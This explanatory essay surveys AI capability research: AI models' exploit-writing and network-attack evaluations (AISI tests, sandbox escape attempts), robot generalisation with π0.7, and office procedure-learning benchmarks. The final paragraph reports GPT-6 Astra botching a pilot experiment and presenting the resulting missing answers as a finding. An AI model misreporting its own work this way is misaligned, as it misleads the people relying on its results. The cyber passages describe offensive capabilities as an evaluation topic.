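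Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described its models' hacking skill up to that point as a by-product of building useful assistants. A small team at the company then deliberately trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to be better at finding and patching flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploits. Anthropic has not said whether Mythos Preview had similar training.

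Claude models were already good at finding security flaws before Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws by February, with little or no prompting.

### How practice at programming could produce a hacker

Suppose a library's software subtracts one from a member's count of borrowed books whenever a book comes back. If somebody returns a book they never borrowed, the count can drop below zero, and another part of the software may treat the negative number as room for an extra loan. A programmer would call this a bug, and a security specialist would call it a vulnerability if members could trigger it on purpose. Both would find it the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and running it to check.

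In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview received a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a security flaw in a program. The model read the code, formed a theory, ran the program to test it, and reported any flaw it found. It takes the same steps when it repairs ordinary software, a task that developers train models on intensively.

Writing an exploit takes more than this, because it means making a program misbehave in a precise way despite its defences, which ordinary programming rarely requires. Attacking a whole network also involves exploring unfamiliar machines and avoiding detection by the people who guard them. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless consider exploit writing mostly mechanical, because it combines well-known building blocks. A model could have read about those blocks during its first stage of training and lacked only the planning and persistence to put them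 together.

This could also explain why the skill appeared so suddenly. If an exploit takes twenty steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 36%. A developer who counts only finished exploits would see a thirtyfold jump, although the success rate at each step had risen by less than a fifth. Real exploits are easier to complete than this, because a model can often retry a failed step, but the same effect applies to any long task.

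### Large gains in exploits, smaller ones in finding flaws

Anthropic's own figures show the largest gains in exploits. The figures come from its April announcement, its *System Card* (2026) for the model, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger 1,507 known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |
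| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, apparently in 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | Gain full control through 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 15 | 157 |

On CyberGym, a model only has to show that the flaw exists, and the older model did nearly as well as Mythos. The other three tests require a working exploit.

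Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful runs in the Firefox test used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Over both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

Academic researchers built most of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but Anthropic ran its own models on them. The ExploitBench researchers checked the results. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, had privately discussed a plan for exploiting a flaw with another specialist, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan, although Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

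The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

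Each challenge tests a single skill, so AISI also built simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish the other network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment.

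A later version of the same model did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The test networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply to small, poorly protected organisations whose networks an attacker has already entered.

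In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single scale and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

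Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in the model's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as companies began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. A better comparison is curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

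The large jump was therefore in exploit writing, which Anthropic says it avoided training in 2025. Either the skill emerged without being a training target, or Anthropic had started to train it.

### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

The competing explanation is that Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to receive heavy reinforcement learning on security tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown that this happened, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

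Hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Free software provides many varied tasks, and a computer can check whether an attempt worked, as with AISI's hidden pieces of text. Anthropic also had most of what this training required, since it had built practice environments for programming and had tested its models' hacking skill for years as a safety measure. Turning those tests into training exercises would have taken little extra work.

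The uneven pattern of improvement also suggests targeted training. Mythos Preview improved enormously at exploits, substantially at programming and less in most other areas. Larger models trained on more text tend to improve a little at everything, whereas a sharp rise in one skill usually means that developers trained for it, as they did with competition mathematics and programming the year before.

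Anthropic has also shown that it can adjust this skill separately. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability. This is only weak evidence about whether Mythos was trained to hack, because a company could suppress a by-product as easily as a skill it had trained on purpose.

The first evidence for Anthropic's account is its own statement, which is public, specific and signed by the people who tested the model. If Anthropic had trained the model to write exploits, denying it would risk a serious scandal, since employees would know. The explanation based on twenty-step tasks also accounts for some of the unevenness, because a general gain in persistence would help most with the longest tasks.

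Trends in related skills also fit Anthropic's account. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using data from the research non-profit METR. Similar rates are what we would expect if hacking skill grows out of programming skill. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the security trend by a wide margin, while adding Mythos to the software data shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4 months. This difference might suggest targeted training. However, one model rarely moves a fitted trend much, and the security estimate for Mythos is very uncertain because it completed all six of AISI's longest tasks in every attempt.

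Both explanations may be partly right. A model trained to find and patch flaws, as Sonnet 4.5 was, could learn enough about how they work to exploit them without ever practising exploitation. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits, but the same claim about finding flaws would be harder to defend.

### What rival models suggest

GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, so the skill evidently did not depend on a secret that only Anthropic had. General progress at both companies would explain this result, but so would both companies training on security tasks, which would be natural because the subject suits reinforcement learning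 so well.

If security exercises matter more than a model's size, smaller developers should be able to copy the result fairly quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2, the best model with downloadable weights, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this did not predict whether such models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made.

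By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months and reported that a newer version, GLM 5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Exploit writing has therefore spread beyond the largest American companies, but we don't know how GLM's developers trained it either, so its progress doesn't show how Anthropic's model acquired the skill.

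### Why outsiders cannot settle it

Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos Preview as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also mentions "substantial post-training", the stage that includes reinforcement learning, but does not list the exercises. This description fits either explanation.

More testing of the finished model would not do much to show whether it was trained to hack. A model that had practised exploits for months could pass the same tests as one that had picked up the skill from programming. Testing on undiscovered flaws rules out one kind of recall, because a model cannot have read about a flaw that nobody knew existed. This is why Anthropic prefers undiscovered flaws to known ones, for which Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. But finding a new flaw does not show that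 a model was never trained to find flaws, just as new puzzle grids on ARC-AGI-2 did not rule out training on similar puzzles.

To check the developer's claim, an investigator would need the list of reinforcement-learning exercises, the share that involved security, and what the scoring rewarded. Intermediate versions of the model, saved during training, would show whether hacking skill rose steadily with programming skill or jumped when a certain set of exercises began. The best evidence would come from comparing two copies, one trained with the security exercises and one without. This would be expensive at the scale of Mythos Preview, but a developer could do it with a smaller model. An outside auditor could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement.

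Even with the records, people could reasonably disagree about whether an exercise in repairing a crash counts as a close imitation of writing an exploit, since repairing a crash involves part of what an exploit requires.

### A list of trained skills is not a list of abilities

If Anthropic's account is right, general training produced a major ability that the company discovered through later testing. In March, Anthropic wrote that its best public model was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, it was withholding Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to exploit flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a complete, working exploit.

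Under the competing explanation, Anthropic was less surprised, and the case is weaker evidence of emergence. The practical lesson changes little, because outsiders would have been misled about what the model had practised and would still have had to test it to find out what it could do. A drill's specification lists everything it can do, but a general model's abilities include combinations of skills that its developer may never have tried, so buyers, including governments, cannot rely on the developer's list.

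AISI observed that estimates of a model's ability can change considerably with later versions of the same model. Only one of the two versions of Mythos Preview it tested finished Cooling Tower. Tests also show only the minimum a model can do, since a larger computing budget or a better harness may bring out more. AISI capped each network attempt at 100 million tokens and expected results to keep improving beyond that.

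### How the skill does on the five checks

The individual flaws Mythos Preview found count as new, since many had gone unnoticed for a decade or more. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, whose flaws came to light after the model's training data ended. It was the only model that exploited all 12 in simulation, with eight attempts at each. It is not known whether the hacking skill itself was untrained, and the model did not start from scratch, because its training data included a great deal about security.

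The number of attempts Claude Mythos made is easier to judge for finding flaws than for learning how to find them. Anthropic ran its harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic has not disclosed how much the model practiced during training, and the amount may have been enormous.

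Mythos Preview did most of the work on the solutions itself. Anthropic's harness assigned each copy of the model to a different file, and the model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered the reports. People designed this procedure and chose the targets, but they did not tell the model where the flaws were. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the organisers supplied information about each flaw, so those tests measure only what the model did with that information.

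Claude Mythos's reliability depends on the task. It solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials of each, but succeeded on only 17% of ExploitGym's tasks. Some of those tasks use flaws that probably cannot produce the required result, and Epoch AI's correction for this would raise the rate to about 27%. The model also failed to break out of a properly configured and fully updated test environment, and its scores on undefended networks do not show how it would perform against active defenders.

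Mythos Preview's general hacking skill lasts because it is in the model's weights, but what the model works out about a particular program is lost after the session unless the harness saves a report.

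## π0.7: a robot given tasks missing from its training data

Claude Mythos could have learned the building blocks of an exploit by reading, but a robot can't learn to fold a shirt that way. A written description leaves out how tightly to hold the cloth and how to recover when a corner slips, and a robot needs that information as movements of its own joints. Developers usually get it by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely while software records the camera images and the movements. An hour of recording takes at least an hour of somebody's time, and recordings from one arm may not suit another with a different reach, weight or gripper. Physical tasks are a separate test of whether AI systems can learn skills they weren't trained on, because the web has plenty of information about these tasks but few of the movements in a form a robot can use.

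For years, developers collected a separate data set and trained a separate model for each task. *Introducing S1*, the robotics company Skild AI's account of the model it released in August 2026, says that even a moderately complex task needs tens to hundreds of hours of recordings, made in the conditions where the robot will work. Each new task needs its own recordings, so each model is narrow, much like AlphaZero's chess player. Skild sells an alternative and has a motive to stress the drawbacks of this approach, but the practice is still common. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an October announcement from Physical Intelligence, the US start-up that made π0.7, describes a service in which customers upload their own recordings and *fine-tune* a model (train it further) for each application.

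### From camera image to movement

π0.7 belongs to a family of models that began with Google's RT-2 in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it to output robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although Swift appeared nowhere in the robot recordings. The model had learned who she was from the web and how to move a can from the recordings. Researchers call this kind of system a *vision-language-action model*.

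*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes the version that Physical Intelligence built on the same principle. It joins two neural networks. The larger one, based on a Google model with 4 billion weights, processes the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instructions. The smaller one, with 860 million weights, turns the larger network's output into movements. It plans 50 steps at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps while the model prepares the next batch.

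The training data mixes recordings of many tasks on many robots with videos of people and with earlier models' own attempts, including failures. A model that imitates careful and botched recordings of shirt folding equally will fold somewhere in between. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When running the robot, operators ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

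Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models on laundry data, four with labels and four without. Within each group, the models learned from the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or from all of them. The labelled models kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while the unlabelled ones could get worse.

π0.7 also receives a description of the next small step, such as "pick up the peeler", and can receive pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generating model draws these pictures, at least every four seconds. A picture settles details that a sentence leaves open, such as where on a fridge handle to grip. It can also correct a habit. The recordings showed robots taking food from a fridge to a microwave, never the other way, and π0.7 needed the generated pictures to do the task in reverse.

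### New rooms, new arms

Physical Intelligence had already tackled an easier kind of novelty with π0.5, released in April 2025. The company says in its list of releases that π0.5 could control a robot "to clean up an entirely new kitchen or bedroom", although the model had practised tidying. On Chollet's scale this is a step towards a household robot that can make coffee in any stranger's kitchen, but it doesn't show whether the robot can do a job it has never practised. π0.7 was clearly better than π0.5 at following instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were missing from its training data, and its developers then changed the robot and the task as well.

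For the laundry test, Physical Intelligence used a pair of UR5e arms, heavy industrial machines that are hard to steer precisely. The company had recorded folding on other robots, mostly small, light ones, but never on this one. An attempt to fold a T-shirt counted as a success only if it included three folds, each aligned to within five inches, and the finished shirt received the top rating. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time.

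For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice. They knew the smaller robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time. They earned 90.9% of the available points, compared with the robot's 85.6%.

These figures are less exact than they look. Thirty attempts can produce a success rate of 80% or 83.3% but not 80.6%, and Ai and colleagues do not explain the difference or say in their text how many attempts the robot made. If it also made 30, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Arkhangelskiy (2026) notes in *PhAIL* that tests on real robots typically use 25 or fewer runs per condition and almost never report such ranges. The ten people in the human baseline folded shirts by remote control,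 and they would almost certainly have folded nearly every shirt with their own hands.

The way π0.7 folded is better evidence of generalisation than the percentage. On the small robot, operators tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their position and reach. In another test, the recordings showed a short two-armed robot holding a grocery bag open with one arm and putting shirts in with the other. π0.7 did the job with a single long arm by dropping the shirts in from above. It adapted the method to the robot's body, though it may have learned the vertical grip from the other tasks on UR5e arms in its training data.

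π0.7 also matched models that Physical Intelligence had trained separately for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it finished more boxes and more of the hardest laundry per hour than they did. But its training data included those specialists' own attempts, and a version trained without any of the recordings that robots had made on their own did markedly worse. The comparison shows that one model can hold many skills at a specialist's level. Whether it can add one by itself is a different matter.

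### The sweet potato and the air fryer

In the best-known attempt at a new task, the developers tested π0.7 with an air fryer, though they had not recorded any robot cooking with one. In the first trial they gave it a single instruction, "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot managed part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish.

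Next, a person talked the robot through the job one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". This worked much better. The older models, π0.5 and π0.6, did very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they could not reliably follow unfamiliar instructions.

After several coached sessions, the developers fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 on the coach's instructions. The copy watches the scene and gives the next instruction, and the original model moves the arms. The robot then loaded the air fryer without a human coach, and nobody had recorded any new movements for the task. Ai and colleagues did the same for five unfamiliar tasks, and the robot performed roughly as well alone as it had with live coaching.

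The developers then searched the training data to find out where the robot had learned what an air fryer was. They found two of their own recordings, in which a robot pushed a frying basket in or moved it along a counter, and some material from DROID, a public collection of robot data. The company describes all of it as quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this because the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. Apart from using a sweet potato instead of a bottle, the robot's task differed little from the one in the video.

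### Recombining movements and learning new ones

Physical Intelligence argues that the dispute matters little, because combining known movements to do a new job is what *compositional generalisation* means, and a customer will not care whether the robot already knew the movements. This is reasonable from a customer's point of view. Suppose a robot knows 30 movements and might apply them to any of 200 objects, which makes 6,000 combinations. If recordings of 600 let it handle the rest, the company avoids having to record the other 5,400. The robot still has only 30 movements, though, and will fail at a job that needs a different one.

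Human skills are combinations too. A pianist learning a new sonata uses finger movements she has made thousands of times, yet she still learns something. But she works out the difficult passages herself and improves with practice. In the air-fryer task, the coach decided what to do and in which order. The robot connected the words "open the air fryer" with an appliance that barely appeared in its training data and a movement that would open it. That is a real achievement, but it falls short of working out how to cook a potato. The version that later ran without the coach is a better candidate for a new skill, since it could do something that π0.7 could not do at first. It had learned the order of the steps from a teacher, as apprentices often do.

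Ai and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on where the ability comes from. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that covered the widest variety of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first was much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan, and the second was not. Variety evidently helps the model with tasks it has not practised, but the removed recordings may also have been the ones most similar to the test tasks. To settle the air-fryer question, the company would have to remove every air-fryer recording from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test, which would be expensive.

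### Robot results since April 2026

Skild's S1 learns a task from a single video of a person doing it, with no change to its weights. In one demonstration, the robot began potting a plant 11 minutes after staff started recording themselves doing it. Skild also compared two versions of the model, each trained on 100,000 hours of data. On tasks missing from that data, the version that learned from videos got 66% of the steps right, while the version that followed written instructions got 9%. Skild ran these tests itself, and its staff stepped in after failures so that they could grade every step. Without that help, a robot that got 66% of steps right would seldom finish a long task, though Skild reports that S1 often tries again after a mistake.

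*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of several general-purpose chat models on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. When the models chose each movement themselves, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers also tested models on a pinball-like game they had invented, so no model could have seen it before. In that game and in a balancing task, newer models generally did no better than older ones on the first attempt but improved much more on later attempts.

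GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was far better at moving real arms. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, which took five iterations. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In a separate trial at Carnegie Mellon University, Astra copied a new task on the first attempt from one video of a person.

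More systematic tests on real machines come from XDOF, a robot infrastructure company. In its Ember-0 test, a two-armed robot tries 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 41.2% two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a crumpled T-shirt, which no AI had done in the test before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, general language models held the top two places in a combined index of robot tests, ahead of every model built for robots. It adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real machines are still unsolved.

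Rankings like this depend on which tasks the organisers choose. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 tasks that GPT-6 Astra briefly led. Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialist models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the winner.

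Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closest to testing learning. Each language model gets five practice runs at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then tries each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, the most of nine models. It got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. None of the nine put any laundry in the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models could navigate to objects but often could not grasp them.

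### How much the robots learned for themselves

Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain which tasks were new to π0.7, because such a large data set may contain related behaviour under another label. In the folding task, only the arms were new. The Decoder's finding makes it doubtful that the air-fryer task was new. The pancake flip that S1 performed after watching a video is more likely to be a new movement, but outsiders have only Skild's word that its training data contained nothing like it. The same problem applies to the language models, because OpenAI employs roboticists and nobody outside the company can check how much robot data Astra learned from.

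During the test, the newer systems get one video or five practice runs, about what a new employee might get. Before the test, S1 had trained on data that would take more than eleven years to play back nonstop. A thirty-year-old worker has been awake for longer than that, but has spent little of that time on kitchen chores.

The source of the solution varies between results. π0.7 found its own way to grip a shirt with unfamiliar arms, but a coach gave it the order of steps for the air fryer, and S1 gets its whole plan from a demonstrator. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote its own instructions during practice, while a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced. The harness matters as much for robots as it did for the ARC games. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment that kept the same language model but changed the control software, which raised a robot arm's success at standing bottles upright from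 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Reliability is π0.7's weakest point. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has practised, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A robot that broke something in one of every four loads of dishes would be too unreliable for a kitchen. In a side test on the simulated humanoid, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although their instructions included a warning that it was fragile.

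The robots retain what they learn in different ways. π0.7 retains what it learns from coaching because the developers write those lessons into the weights of the copy of the model that gives the instructions. S1 needs to see its video again each time. The language models in the humanoid test keep a written record, and a mistake in it will carry over to every later scene.

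## Office work: learning from instructions and from past attempts

Office systems built on language models, like the models in the humanoid-robot test, keep what they learn by writing notes. A new employee in an insurer's claims department learns from the manual, colleagues and the first fifty claims, and after a few months rarely needs to look anything up. A language model can read the whole manual in seconds, but because its weights stay fixed, it has to reread the manual and its notes for every claim.

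Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it, which researchers call *continual learning*. One obstacle is that a model's abilities depend on the same weights, so long training on one task can damage others. Researchers have known about this *catastrophic forgetting* since the late 1980s. A model that learned from every customer might also reveal one firm's files to another, and it would keep changing after its developer had tested it. A firm can pay to fine-tune its own copy, but it has to prepare the examples first.

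Most firms therefore use written procedures. A procedure for expense claims might require the model to convert foreign receipts at the rate on the day of purchase, and might include a small program that does the conversion. When a session starts, the harness shows the model only the name and a one-line description of each procedure, and the model opens those that seem relevant. AI companies call these files "skills", which is confusing because a model that has the file may not be able to carry out the procedure.

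### Learning a language from one book

An early test of learning from written instructions used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a word list, a few hundred translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar, and asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the book.

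In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested whether models that seemed to apply a grammar book's rules had learned from its explanations or from its translated example sentences. Almost all the improvement came from the examples. The models had still learned during use, but by in-context learning from sentence pairs, whereas a clerk who has to apply a new tax rule may have no worked examples to copy.

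Kalamang is a weaker test in 2026. The grammar is free to download and the experiment is well known, so the language may be in a recent model's training data. Much of the research has moved to office and technical tasks, where the model reads a work procedure and a program checks the result.

### Working from an expert's procedure

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, software, natural science and office work. Li and colleagues estimate that a specialist would need more than an hour for 81 of them. Each task comes with procedures that people wrote for that kind of work. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the procedures and three times without. The average success rate was 33.9% without the procedures and 50.5% with them.

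The same model did the same tasks both ways, so this comparison separates learning from existing skill better than a single score does. The 33.9% reflects what the model already knew. A procedure could still have given away the answer, so Li and colleagues required procedure writers to address a class of problems and used a filter to reject procedures that contained a task's filenames, expected results or telltale numbers. The task instructions never specified which procedure to open.

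The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Office tasks gained 12.6 points, from 40.5% to 53.0%. Li and colleagues think that procedures help most in fields that training covered thinly, as we would expect if the models were learning from the procedures.

The 16.6-point average probably overstates how much a procedure helps with ordinary work, because the organisers rejected candidate tasks on which procedures made no measurable difference. The procedures can also contain ready-made programs, templates and worked examples, so the average does not show how much the written explanations contributed. The Kalamang result gives reason to suspect that much of the gain came from the examples and programs.

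Even with expert instructions, the models failed half the time. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, failed about a third of its attempts. The test did not include any of the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Can a model write its own procedures?

Li and colleagues had three of their combinations write a procedure before starting each task and then work from it. All three scored lower than they did without one, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Sometimes the model never opened the file it had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the file contained errors stated with confidence. This is not surprising, since a procedure written before the first attempt cannot draw on experience with the task.

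*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model improve its procedures by trial and error. The model attempts a task with the current version, studies the record of what went wrong, and drafts one or two new versions. A program scores them, and a separate copy of the model, which sees only the evidence, can reject any of them. The model may test up to four versions of each procedure. In October 2026, Tao and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna throughout and making five attempts per task.

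| Procedure | All 83 tasks | Office (14 tasks) | Finance (9 tasks) | Mathematics (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 68.6% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
| Written by the model beforehand | 42.9% | 67.1% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Written by people | 56.4% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Refined automatically | 60.7% | 70.0% | 26.7% | 92.0% |

Overall, the refined procedures beat the human ones by 18 successes in 415 attempts. The margin is small, but the refined procedures also did better when Tao and colleagues changed the model (66.5% against 61.2%) and when they changed the harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

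Office work got almost none of the benefit, and the big gains came in mathematics, media production and software. The 68.6% and 70.0% in the office column are 48 and 49 successes out of 70. For office and finance tasks together, the model succeeded in 61 of 115 attempts with the refined procedures, 61 with none and 66 with the human ones. An expert in finance may know conventions that a model can't work out from a failed test, but this is only a guess, since there were only nine finance tasks.

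The refined procedures also seem to contain different knowledge from the human instructions. On 19 tasks that the model could not do either alone or with human instructions, it succeeded 30.5% of the time with refined procedures. But on tasks that it could not do alone and did at least 40% of the time with human instructions, it succeeded only 29.2% of the time with refined procedures.

This method needs a program that can score each attempt, which Tao and colleagues name as a limitation. This limitation matters a great deal in office work, because a program can check whether a spreadsheet adds up but can seldom judge whether a memo will persuade the finance director.

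The model also improved the written procedure it used to improve other procedures. Without that step, the overall score would have been 55.9% instead of 60.7%. Tao and colleagues attribute the gain to a stricter rule that the model added, which counted a fault as fixed only if the next attempt got further at the point where the last one had failed. Previously, the model had counted a fault as fixed if the new text mentioned it.

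### Learning from the first attempt

In Peng, Yin and colleagues' *EvoClawBench* (2026), a model does a task, receives a summary of its work and its marks, and writes a procedure for the task. A fresh copy then does the same task using only that procedure. Most of the 100 tasks contain five to ten similar problems, which gives the model something to generalise from. Peng and colleagues ran five models in each of two harnesses.

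The results were mixed. In the nanobot harness, MiniMax-M2.7 improved from 90.97% to 94.50%, GPT-5.4 mini gained about one point, and Qwen3.6-Plus lost two. GPT-5.4 stayed at 96%, which left little room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.77% to 0.99%.

The collapse is probably weak evidence about learning. It happened in three of the ten cases, and in all three the model had produced no procedures. A fresh copy with no notes should have done about as well as the first one did, so something else in those runs most likely broke. Peng and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition, so changes of a point or two are meaningless. Their figures on text use are more reliable. For MiniMax-M2.7, the whole process used nearly four times as much text as just doing the task, and the model gained 3.5 points on a task it had already seen.

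*Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an AI system can apply what it learns from office work to new cases. A student model practises on a single task and writes a procedure. Every ten steps, a stronger teacher model looks at the student's work and can question an assumption or suggest a check, but it cannot do the task or edit the procedure. Fresh copies of the student then use the procedure on 155 cases that the student did not practise on, in 22 groups of related tasks.

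The share of cases the student got entirely right rose from 32.5% to about 50%, and its score with partial credit rose from 72.3 to 80.1. That score was only 72.8 when the teacher wrote the procedure itself, and 74.8 when the teacher commented after the student had finished. Advice seems to have worked best while the student could still try it out.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from guided practice and apply what it learned to new cases in a new session. However, the student had help that new employees don't always get. It was told how later cases might differ from the practice one, and its teacher could supervise without getting tired.

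### Epoch AI's own work as a test

SkillsBench and its successors use tasks that a program can grade. Epoch AI, the research group that reviewed Claude Mythos, instead gave models its own work and had people grade it by hand to the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In the October round, the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

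Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities.

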